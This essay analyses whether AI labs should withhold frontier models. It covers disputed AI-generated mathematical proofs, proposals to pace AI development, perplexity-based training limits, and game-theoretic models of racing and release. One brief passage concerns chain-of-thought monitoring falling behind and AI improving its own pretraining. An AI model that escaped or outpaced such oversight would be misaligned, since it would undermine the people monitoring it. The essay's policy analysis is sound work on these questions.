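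Much of this work still needs checking. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026) and revised another fourteen (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, 2026). By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. If each group answers one problem, the model produced something worth publishing about once every eleven attempts. That rate is still remarkable, but readers who see only the successes will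 think it is higher.

A Lean check can also mislead people about what a lab has proved. Lean confirms that the code proves the statement written in it, but someone still has to check that the lab is advertising that same statement. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* gives an example from OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the one in the paper, although Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a valid solution.

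In late October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. It left the 1,147-page proof with five physicists, who initially kept it secret. After they released the Lean code, Peter Woit of Columbia University argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI had shown only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he complained that a month of secrecy had left nobody able to challenge the company's claims. Woit is a harsh critic of publicity in physics, and others received the result more warmly. But running the code can't settle his first objection, which is about what the theorem means.

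The best-checked result comes from Anthropic. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, posted a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, announced in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had full confidence in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

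But mathematicians don't yet understand the proof. Alpöge released no readable version, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that his machine-written draft runs to more than 250,000 pages. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

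The checks also can't show how much of the work the model did, though they make the theorem about as certain as software can. Outsiders have only the account of Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, who says that he steered the research and that Claude found the crucial steps. Mills reports that Alpöge used an unreleased research version of Claude, but International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that Alpöge's announcement didn't name the version.

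Results like these can still impress investors. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) suggests that the October manuscripts could help OpenAI before its planned listing by making its models look close to human-level general intelligence. Anthropic's case fits this explanation less well. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge made his discovery on 15 November and asked Amodei whether he could announce it, because the listing was so close. He posted the proof the day after the shares began trading, too late to affect the price Anthropic had sold them at.

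### Who pays for the research

A lab can attract attention with a proof, but it still needs money for chips. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that "Holding a model back is expensive", and that people who worry mainly about superintelligence forget that labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year". To do that, the founder said, labs have to show investors growing revenue. In the quarter when Anthropic earned over 80% of its revenue from recent models, those sales also helped pay for the research that a withheld model would speed up.

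Faster research eventually has to produce something the lab can sell. If a lab keeps one model for six months, builds a much better successor and sells that, it may earn back the income it gave up. If it keeps the successor as well, for the same reasons, it has a second training bill and still no income from either model. The argument for withholding is therefore stronger for a single model than as a permanent rule, unless the lab has some other source of money.

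Some of the researchers thought a lab inside a larger technology company would have more freedom to keep its best model to itself. Google, for example, can pay for AI research out of its advertising business. Anthropic and OpenAI depend much more on selling AI. To keep their best model private, they would need smaller models or other products that sell nearly as well as it would have, or investors willing to fund several years of research on a model those investors can't try.

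## The view that labs can hold back only together

A lab that keeps its best model off the market loses customers mostly to rivals that are selling theirs. If the rivals held back comparable models at the same time, customers would have nothing better to move to, and each lab would lose much less by waiting. Labs could do this joint withholding by agreement or by each making the same choice. People who think labs can hold back only together believe that many labs would like to be more cautious but can't afford to be while their competitors keep releasing their best models.

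The best-known supporters of this view in 2026 worked at the labs. *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement from July, described the pressure on labs not to slow down unilaterally. Amodei linked to it in September when he published a plan for Anthropic and its rivals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote two essays that autumn. Both men wrote mainly about pacing, so their proposals apply more directly to training than to release.

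### Why a lab might not slow down alone

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". He also writes that a developer who refuses to build the technology may simply leave it to authoritarian governments. These are separate reasons not to slow down alone. Commercial pressure makes caution expensive, though a lab with enough cash could bear the expense. But even that lab's caution would achieve very little if someone else built the dangerous system anyway.

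Pachocki relies more on the second reason. The Tribune's *‘No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise’* reports that in "An Alien Mind", published on 6 September, he said OpenAI would unilaterally stop scaling up its models if necessary, but that "broader interventions are required". He didn't think any lab understood how to align and monitor its models well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The Indian Express's *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay* quotes his hope for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". He suggested that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce those bars.

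A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), finds a contradiction in Pachocki's essay. His strongest reason for continuing to train smarter models fast was that OpenAI needs them to defend against other people's AI. The commentary argues that if OpenAI must be fast and everyone should slow down, only the first will ever happen. The criticism is fair, but it also describes the problem that Pachocki wants shared rules to solve, since every other lab can give the same reason for going fast. Constantin (2026) points out in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that, on the day Pachocki published the essay, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for each day its human staff worked.

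Neither company says it can hold back only if its rivals do. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) promises that OpenAI will slow or stop developing or deploying any system it can't make safe enough. Anthropic warned investors that caution could slow its models' progress, which would have made little sense if it meant to slow down only when everyone else did. But Amodei thinks the industry could usefully spend an extra year or two on safety before models reach critical levels of capability, far longer than any delay either company has announced.

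### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's first step is for every frontier lab to give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. They would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The other two steps depend on it, because competitors have little reason to trust a promise to slow down if they can't check it.

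In the second step, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei concedes some of this is "legally challenging" and would need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes him as saying companies should start setting voluntary standards while legislators work on the laws.

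In the third step, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, which he expects to be hard to verify. Meanwhile, he would restrict China's access to advanced chips and do more to prevent the theft and unauthorised distillation of American models. The second step also depends on these measures, because American labs would be reluctant to slow down together if Chinese labs could use the time to overtake them.

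In November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asked for risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

The November essay also describes a way for one lab to influence the others without an agreement, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. But a rival gives up little by adopting a better testing method, whereas copying a six-week training delay sets its training back six weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,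 adds that Anthropic also encourages others to race by racing to build stronger models itself.

### A common limit on training

Labs that agree to slow down need some way to measure how far each has got. Pachocki suggested one on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. For every position it assigns a probability to each possible token. Log-perplexity measures how well it does this on text it hasn't trained on:

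log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score zero. A score of 0.69 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on a sample of the company's internal code. The percentages below convert these scores into the probability the model typically gave to the correct token. They are geometric averages, calculated on the assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

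| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.80 | over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 (expected) | 50–51% | New capabilities he can't yet identify |

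Pachocki admits that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He extrapolates his expectation for the last row from recent progress and doesn't claim that anything special happens at 50%. The step from 0.76 to 0.69 is about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but he thinks each improvement matters more as a model gets closer to the best possible score, which nobody knows.

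He wants labs to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a specific safety milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking the reasoning a model writes out as it works for signs of trouble. He considers this urgent because AI could begin making fundamental improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts monitoring would keep up.

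PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki didn't propose a number for the first limit or a date for agreeing on one. He expects new capabilities in the range of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't say how far short of it labs should stop. He also leaves open who would decide that the milestone had been reached and what would happen to a lab that crossed the limit early.

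### Whether labs' scores can be compared

Labs split text into tokens differently, which changes their scores. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character piece of code equally well, so the logarithms in the formula add up to −200 for both. One lab's software splits the code into 250 tokens, so its model scores 0.80. The other lab's software splits it into 325 tokens, so its model scores about 0.62 and appears to have passed 0.68, even though it is no better than the first.

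In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) says the proposal would put Anthropic at a disadvantage. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple limit would stop Anthropic first. Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that the company hadn't made a specific proposal and that the scores were easy to adjust. They appear to be right that the scores are easy to adjust, since dividing by characters instead of tokens gives both models in the example a score of 0.20. But Davidmanheim's complaint was that a company acting in good faith shouldn't leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting.

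The choice of test material is harder to correct for. OpenAI is unlikely to give competitors its internal code, and a model trained on a different mix of data might score badly on that code and still be very capable. Labs could agree on a shared test set, but they would have to keep it out of everyone's training data. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, no comparable scores from other labs are available.

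Even a perfectly comparable score would measure only pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, including teaching models to reason at length. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have distorted the comparison, but Pachocki accepts that reasoning makes models far more capable without improving their perplexity. This is presumably why he wants to base the limits on "perplexity and other measurements".

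Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, would rather limit the computing power labs can use, because he suspects that a lab could deliberately worsen a model's perplexity with hardly any loss of useful ability. Tenobrus, a METR staff member whose post Mowshowitz quotes, isn't sure that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing but prefers it to computing power alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. An agreement would probably need both measures, since labs might manipulate perplexity and a limit on computing power wouldn't account for gains in efficiency.

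### What a joint limit would do to releases

A limit on training also limits what labs can withhold. If Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped training at the same level, neither would have a stronger model to sell or to keep, though each could still choose whether to release the models it had. An agreement not to release models above that level would still let both labs build stronger ones and use them for research.

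| Joint rule | What labs could sell | What labs could use themselves |
|---|---|---|
| No training beyond a set level | Any model within the limit | Any model within the limit |
| No release beyond a set level | Weaker models only | Any model they can build |
| A wait before a new model does AI research | Any model | New models, after a delay |

Elon Musk, who leads xAI, expected something like the second rule. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he endorsed Amodei's call, then added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Labs would then face less commercial pressure to release, but the release gap would grow and labs would keep competing out of public view. This would not address Pachocki's main worry, AI improving its own pretraining, because labs do that work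 internally.

Stein-Perlman thinks a limit on training has a similar weakness. Researchers would keep finding better methods while they waited, and a lab could use them all at once when the limit was lifted. A foreign competitor that stole the methods could use them immediately. Amodei's proposed speed limits on self-improvement address this problem more directly, since they would apply to how labs use AI in their own research. Anthropic's decision to wait 14 days before using a new model for that purpose is a small step in the same direction.

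Anthropic has long supported compulsory risk assessments for commercially released models. If a law covered only those models, a lab with a worrying model could avoid the assessment by keeping it internal.

### The case against a slowdown

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary. The labs' behaviour partly supports him. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run, without waiting for their rivals to do the same. If labs can be relied on to delay a model whenever they find something wrong with it, they may not need an agreement. But such delays don't address faults that the labs' tests fail to find, or a pace of development that leaves too little time for testing.

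Huxiu objects that a slowdown would keep followers permanently behind and that compulsory standards and audits would write the current ranking of companies into law. That depends on the rule. Suppose one lab is four months ahead of another. If both must stop at the leader's current level, the follower catches up in four months. If both must work at half speed, the follower needs eight months to reach that level, and the leader has twice as long to sell a model nobody can match. The objection is therefore much stronger against a speed limit than against a fixed limit like Pachocki's. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice labs' commercial advantage or America's lead. This is unlikely to reassure anyone in China.

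American critics make a similar charge about startups. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping rules for its own benefit. Lehane says frontier rules should apply only to a handful of well-funded labs and shouldn't entrench incumbents. That would exempt most small companies, but one that was catching up would come under the rules just as it became a serious competitor. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* also points to the timing, since Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its AI development.

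The labs have already made some sacrifices. OpenAI's perplexity scores show competitors how far it has got, and Anthropic gave up at least six weeks of pretraining. But joint restraint appeals to labs because they lose less than they would by acting alone, and part of that loss shifts to their customers. Customers can buy from another lab when only one withholds its best model, but when every leading lab does so, they have to use weaker models and may pay more for them.

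Developers of open models could limit that power if they stayed outside the agreement. Epoch AI estimates that open models are about four months behind on average, which suggests they could reach a fixed limit in roughly that time. Customers would then have an alternative, and the labs that had agreed to wait would again lose business to competitors that hadn't.

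## When withholding is a coordination problem and when it is not

The three views differ mainly over what each lab gets when one releases its model and the other withholds. A simple game helps to work out what each view implies. Suppose two equally strong labs, A and B, have each finished a new model. Each must release or withhold it without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented and stand for everything a lab cares about, such as profit, research progress and safety. Higher numbers are better.

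| | B withholds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 4 each | A gets 1, B gets 6 |
| **A releases** | A gets 6, B gets 1 | 3 each |

If both labs withhold, they keep selling their older models to the same customers. If both release, they still share the market but have to cut prices and guard against misuse of the new models. A lab that releases alone takes many of its rival's customers.

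Lab A does better by releasing whatever B does, so it doesn't need to predict B's choice. If B withholds, A gets 6 by releasing and 4 by withholding. If B releases, A gets 3 by releasing and 1 by withholding. B is in the same position, so both labs release and get 3 each, although each would get 4 if both withheld.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and two of the three views fit it. Competition forces each lab to release, and the labs can hold back only if they do so together. Promises alone wouldn't help, because a lab that believed its rival's promise to withhold would gain 2 by releasing its own model.

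The dilemma depends on both labs preferring joint withholding to joint release, and they may not. New models might attract so many new customers that each lab gets 5 when both release. Releasing would still be each lab's best choice, but neither would want an agreement to prevent it. Game theorists call this Deadlock. The only reason to withhold could then be harm to people outside the labs.

Two companies can also think they are in Deadlock when they are in a dilemma. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Each gets 2 points for the round if both choose unsafe development and 1 if both choose safe, but every unsafe choice adds to a company's risk of losing everything at the end. Over a whole race, companies that are always safe expect 59 points each, while companies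 that are always unsafe expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding the loss. If that risk is above about 13%, both would have done better to develop safely, even though unsafe development looked better for both in every round.

### When the model is worth more inside

Now suppose that withholding also has a private benefit, v, because the lab can use more of its chips for research and its rivals can't copy the model. A lab that withholds gets v on top of its payoff in the first table, whatever its rival does. With v = 3, the payoffs become:

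| | B withholds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 7 each | A gets 4, B gets 6 |
| **A releases** | A gets 6, B gets 4 | 3 each |

If B withholds, A gets 4 + v by withholding and 6 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 1 + v by withholding and 3 by releasing. Withholding is better in both cases when v is above 2. Labs in this position don't need an agreement to hold back. An outsider who wanted them to release their models couldn't rely on competition to make them do it, because a rival's release doesn't give a lab a reason to release its own.

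The lab that withholds may still do worse than its rival. If B releases in this game and A withholds, A gets 4 and B gets 6. But A would get only 3 by releasing too, so it has no reason to copy B.

Labs may also differ in how much they gain from withholding. Suppose v is 3 for A and zero for B. A withholds whatever B does, and B, knowing this, releases and gets 6. A then concentrates on research while B serves the market. Neither would gain by switching, so this could last as long as A can pay for its research. Google is a more plausible candidate for A's role than Anthropic or OpenAI because it has advertising income.

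The earlier example of a $5 billion model suggests how large v would have to be in dollars. There, a three-month delay cost the lab between $1.5 billion and $3 billion in profit, so using the model privately for those months would have to be worth more.

### When one release endangers both labs

Suppose v is zero again and releasing these models is dangerous to both labs. A serious attack carried out with one lab's model might lead to lawsuits and harsh regulation for the whole industry. Joint withholding is now worth 7 to each lab because it avoids that danger.

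| | B withholds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 7 each | A gets 1, B gets 6 |
| **A releases** | A gets 6, B gets 1 | 3 each |

A does better by making the same choice as B. It gets 7 rather than 6 by withholding when B withholds, and 3 rather than 1 by releasing when B releases. Both labs withholding and both labs releasing are equilibria, meaning that neither lab gains by changing its choice alone. Both labs prefer the first, but each will withhold only if it expects the other to.

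Lab A does better on average by withholding if p, the chance that B withholds, is above two-thirds. Withholding gives A an average of 7p + 1(1 − p), while releasing gives it 6p + 3(1 − p). In the prisoner's dilemma, an agreement to withhold needs a penalty of more than 2 for breaking it. Here the labs need assurance about each other's plans rather than a penalty, because each prefers to withhold if it is confident enough that the other will.

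The result depends on how the danger arises. Raising the payoff for joint withholding from 4 to 7 has the same effect as leaving it at 4 and taking 3 points off every other outcome. This means one release does all the damage and a second adds none, which could be roughly true of a model that helps criminals break into computers, because they need only one such model.

If each release does separate damage, the coordination problem disappears. Suppose each lab loses h points for every release, whichever lab makes it. A lab then gains 2 − h by releasing, whatever its rival does. If h is 1.5, both labs release and end up with zero points. If h is 2.5, each lab withholds without needing assurance that its rival will too. A lab counts only the damage to itself, so harm that falls mostly on the public might not change its choice.

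People who disagree about racing often disagree about which of these tables is right. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a payoff table to represent the view that rivals should race to build artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities. In that table, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The paper counters that racing increases several risks, that winning may be worth less than supporters of racing think, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If the risks to the racers are large enough, slowing down is in each side's interest. The argument that racing provokes a rival to race applies only if each side can see and respond to what the other does, so it can't apply to a game in which both sides choose once and at the same time.

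In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that each develop a technology and choose when to stop for good. Further development might cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When that risk is high compared with the extra profit, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. Fudenberg and Koh describe this problem as "coordination, not competition".

In an extension of the model, a firm can't be sure its rival is rational, since the rival might be a firm that would never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is middling, the firms might stop immediately or race until disaster strikes, and both outcomes are stable. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Seeing a rival's decision sooner doesn't always help, because at middling trust it can tempt each firm to let the other stop first, though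 very fast detection removes that problem.

Fudenberg and Koh start from remarks at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Someone asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support pausing if all his rivals were certain to pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

Hassabis's answer fits the assurance game, since he was asked what he would do if he could be sure of the others. Amodei's fits either game. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers joint restraint to joint release, with a payoff of 4 instead of 3, but it needs enforcement because it would gain by cheating. Both men were talking about a pause in development, and a public answer to a hypothetical question commits the speaker to very little.

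### Playing the game more than once

Labs face this choice every few months, whenever they finish a new model, so a lab that releases today has to consider what its rival will do next time. Suppose A and B play the first game again with every new model, and both withhold until one of them releases, then release every time after that. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. The threat to release forever is credible because, once A expects B to release every time, A can't do better than releasing too.

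Each lab values next round's payoff at δ times the same payoff today. This number, the discount factor, is lower for a lab that is less patient. A lab that always withholds gets

4 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 4 / (1 − δ)

A lab that releases now gets 6 once and 3 in every later round:

6 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 6 + 3δ / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that withholding is at least as good when 4 ≥ 6 − 3δ. The discount factor therefore has to be at least

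(6 − 4) / (6 − 3) = 2/3

The numerator is what the lab gains by releasing first, and the denominator is the difference between its payoffs from releasing alone and from releasing alongside its rivals. At a discount factor of 0.9, continuing to withhold is worth 40 and releasing is worth 33, so cooperation holds.

The labs could also punish a violation for a limited number of rounds and then return to the arrangement. A lab that breaks the arrangement gains 2 at once and then loses 1 in each round of punishment. At a discount factor of 0.9, its losses total 1.71 over two rounds, which is too little to deter it, and 2.44 over three, which is enough.

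Even patient labs may fail to cooperate, because releasing every time is also an equilibrium. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) makes the same point about firms that keep prices high without an explicit agreement. Economists can use theory to identify when such an arrangement would last, but it gives them little basis for predicting whether a particular industry will arrive at it.

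### If the labs expect the race to end

The threat of future releases deters a lab from releasing now only if the race is likely enough to continue. Suppose there's a 30% chance after each round that the race ends, perhaps because one lab's AI starts improving itself so fast that nobody can catch up. A payoff in the next round is then worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 of the same payoff today. This is below the two-thirds needed for cooperation, so a lab does better by releasing now, which is worth about 11.1, than by continuing to withhold, which is worth about 10.8.

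With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation survives if the chance that the race ends in any given round is no more than about 26%. If a round lasts three months, that is about a 70% chance that the race ends within a year. The labs would have to believe the end was very close before the risk of it alone broke up their cooperation.

Ordinary impatience about money matters less. A discount factor of 0.9 every three months already implies an interest rate of about 52% a year. At 10% a year, the factor would be about 0.98, but the labs could still tolerate at most about a 32% chance of the game ending each round.

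Restraint is harder to sustain when both labs know which round is the last. Neither lab gains from restraint in that round, so both release. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Researchers can avoid this in experiments by ending the game at random. The race in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) lasts at least five rounds, then has a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives nine rounds on average. In the release game, a 20% chance of ending would reduce a discount factor of 0.9 to 0.72, which is just enough for cooperation.

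The example also assumes that the winner gets no extra prize at the end. If releasing alone in the current round helped a lab win a large final prize, the lab would be more tempted to release. For example, raising the lone releaser's payoff from 6 to 10 raises the required discount factor from 0.67 to 0.86.

### How quickly a rival can respond

Labs can cooperate more easily if they can respond to each other at any time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development whenever they like. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed, and AI more capable than safety research can handle creates a risk of disaster. A firm's profit rises at a rate α with its own development and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's. The result depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how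 dangerous it is to race from a point where safety research has kept up with AI capability.

| Effective hazard | Range if α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½ | Result when the firms start level |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing is stable, but permanent pacing isn't |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both stable |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing is stable, but racing at every point isn't |

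When the hazard is below 0.5 in this example, both firms do better if both race, so they are in Deadlock. At any higher hazard, they prefer to pace together and can do so. The prisoner's dilemma has disappeared because neither firm can get far ahead before the other responds.

The dilemma can return if firms keep new models hidden for a while before deploying them. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if this lag is short enough. With a longer lag, a firm can build a lead that its rival discovers too late. Joint withholding could therefore make joint pacing harder, because labs would have to wait longer to judge each other's progress from the models on sale.

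### Why more labs make it harder

Economists usually explain the effect of numbers with a price cartel. Suppose N firms sell the same product at the same cost and agree to charge a high price. Together they earn a profit of 1 in each round, so each gets 1/N. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, and the price war that follows leaves everyone with nothing. The firm keeps to the agreement if

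(1/N) / (1 − δ) ≥ 1

which means that its discount factor has to be at least (N − 1)/N. Each additional firm reduces a member's share of the cartel's profit and leaves it more to take from the others by cheating.

Two firms in a cartel need a discount factor of only 0.5, less than the two-thirds that two labs need in the release game. The cartel's threat is stronger because a price war destroys all profit, whereas two labs that both release still get 3 each. The cartel thresholds therefore don't apply to AI labs, but the reason they rise with the number of competitors does. A lab that releases while four rivals withhold can take customers from all four.

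The number of rivals also matters in the assurance game. Suppose a lab thinks each rival is 90% likely to withhold, that the rivals decide independently, and that one release does as much harm as a release by all of them. To withhold its own model, the lab then needs to be at least two-thirds sure that all of its rivals will withhold theirs.

| Number of firms or labs | Discount factor a price cartel needs | Chance that every rival withholds, at 90% each |
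|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 81% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 66% |

With five labs, the chance falls just below two-thirds, so the lab releases its model even though it trusts each rival and would prefer that nobody released.

Ivaldi and colleagues also show why a small competitor is the hardest to keep in a cartel. If one of two firms has a share s of the market, it will stay in the cartel only if its discount factor is at least 1 − s. A firm with a 20% share needs a discount factor of at least 0.8, because it gives up little by ending the cartel and could take the other 80% of the market. They add that easy entry weakens a cartel, since newcomers will reduce the members' profits whether or not the members cheat. Developers of open models could weaken joint withholding in the same way.

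Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reached a similar conclusion about the speed of research. In Gan's model, labs compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe caused by any lab ruins them all. A lab acting alone would accept a month's delay only if it reduced cumulative hazard (the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period) by at least 0.050 with two labs, 0.083 with three and 0.106 with four. Under a common rule, three labs would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.0025.

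The increase occurs because, with more labs, each one takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates and has more rivals to win the prize from. The second reason accounts for most of the difference in Gan's main example. But Gan chose how strongly an early finish affects the prize so that three racing labs would use half their computing power for research, and the example assumes that full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The direction of the result is therefore more useful than its size, though the direction can also change. If each lab's own danger stays the same as others join, the competitive pressure on a lab is greatest with three labs and then falls, although the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

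Gan's model leaves out what labs earn from customers, so it doesn't directly predict whether they would release their AI models. It does suggest a drawback of secrecy. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Labs that keep both their AI models and their methods secret keep racing each other. In practice, labs would publish more slowly and less completely, and foreign competitors could also read what they published.

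### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that happens only once, so no team can punish another afterwards. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

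Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e (enmity) measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

Suppose there are n teams and nobody knows how capable any of them is. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is about εse/μ. The team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those victories are now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

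s = μ / (en)

or at full safety, s = 1, if the formula gives more than 1. Teams take fewer precautions when there are more of them, when they dislike losing more, and when capability matters less compared with taking risks.

The following chances of disaster come from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
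| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster for five teams that know nothing from 60% to 20%. Adding teams doesn't always make the race more dangerous. It can reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took a large risk.

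Information makes this race more dangerous because a team that finds out its rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety. In the models of Fudenberg and Koh, information often helps firms cooperate, since a firm that sees its rival stop has a reason to stop too. Labs might therefore reduce the pressure on each other by revealing whether they plan to release, but increase it by revealing how good their unreleased models are.

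The teams in this model choose precautions, not release dates, so it applies best to a lab deciding how long to test an AI system before selling it. The teams also compete in a single race in which the winner takes everything. A lab that releases one product a month late can recover with the next, so it should be less willing than these teams to take extreme risks.

### Giving defenders a head start

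The two-lab game leaves out restricted release. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies one kind, in which people who protect software get a new model before people who attack it. The game has three players: a lab, a defender and an adversary. The lab can release the model to both sides at once, keep it from both, or give it to the defender first and make it public some weeks later.

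The defender has more to do than the adversary. It must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. The adversary only has to find the flaw, or work it out from the patch, and then build an attack. Each week in the game, each side tries one step, and a better model makes success more likely.

Giving both sides a better model at the same time hardly helps the defender. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34. Withholding the new model from everyone gives the defender no advantage either. In the main example, the lab does best by giving the defender Mythos Preview 24 weeks before the adversary, which brings the frequency back to 0.27.

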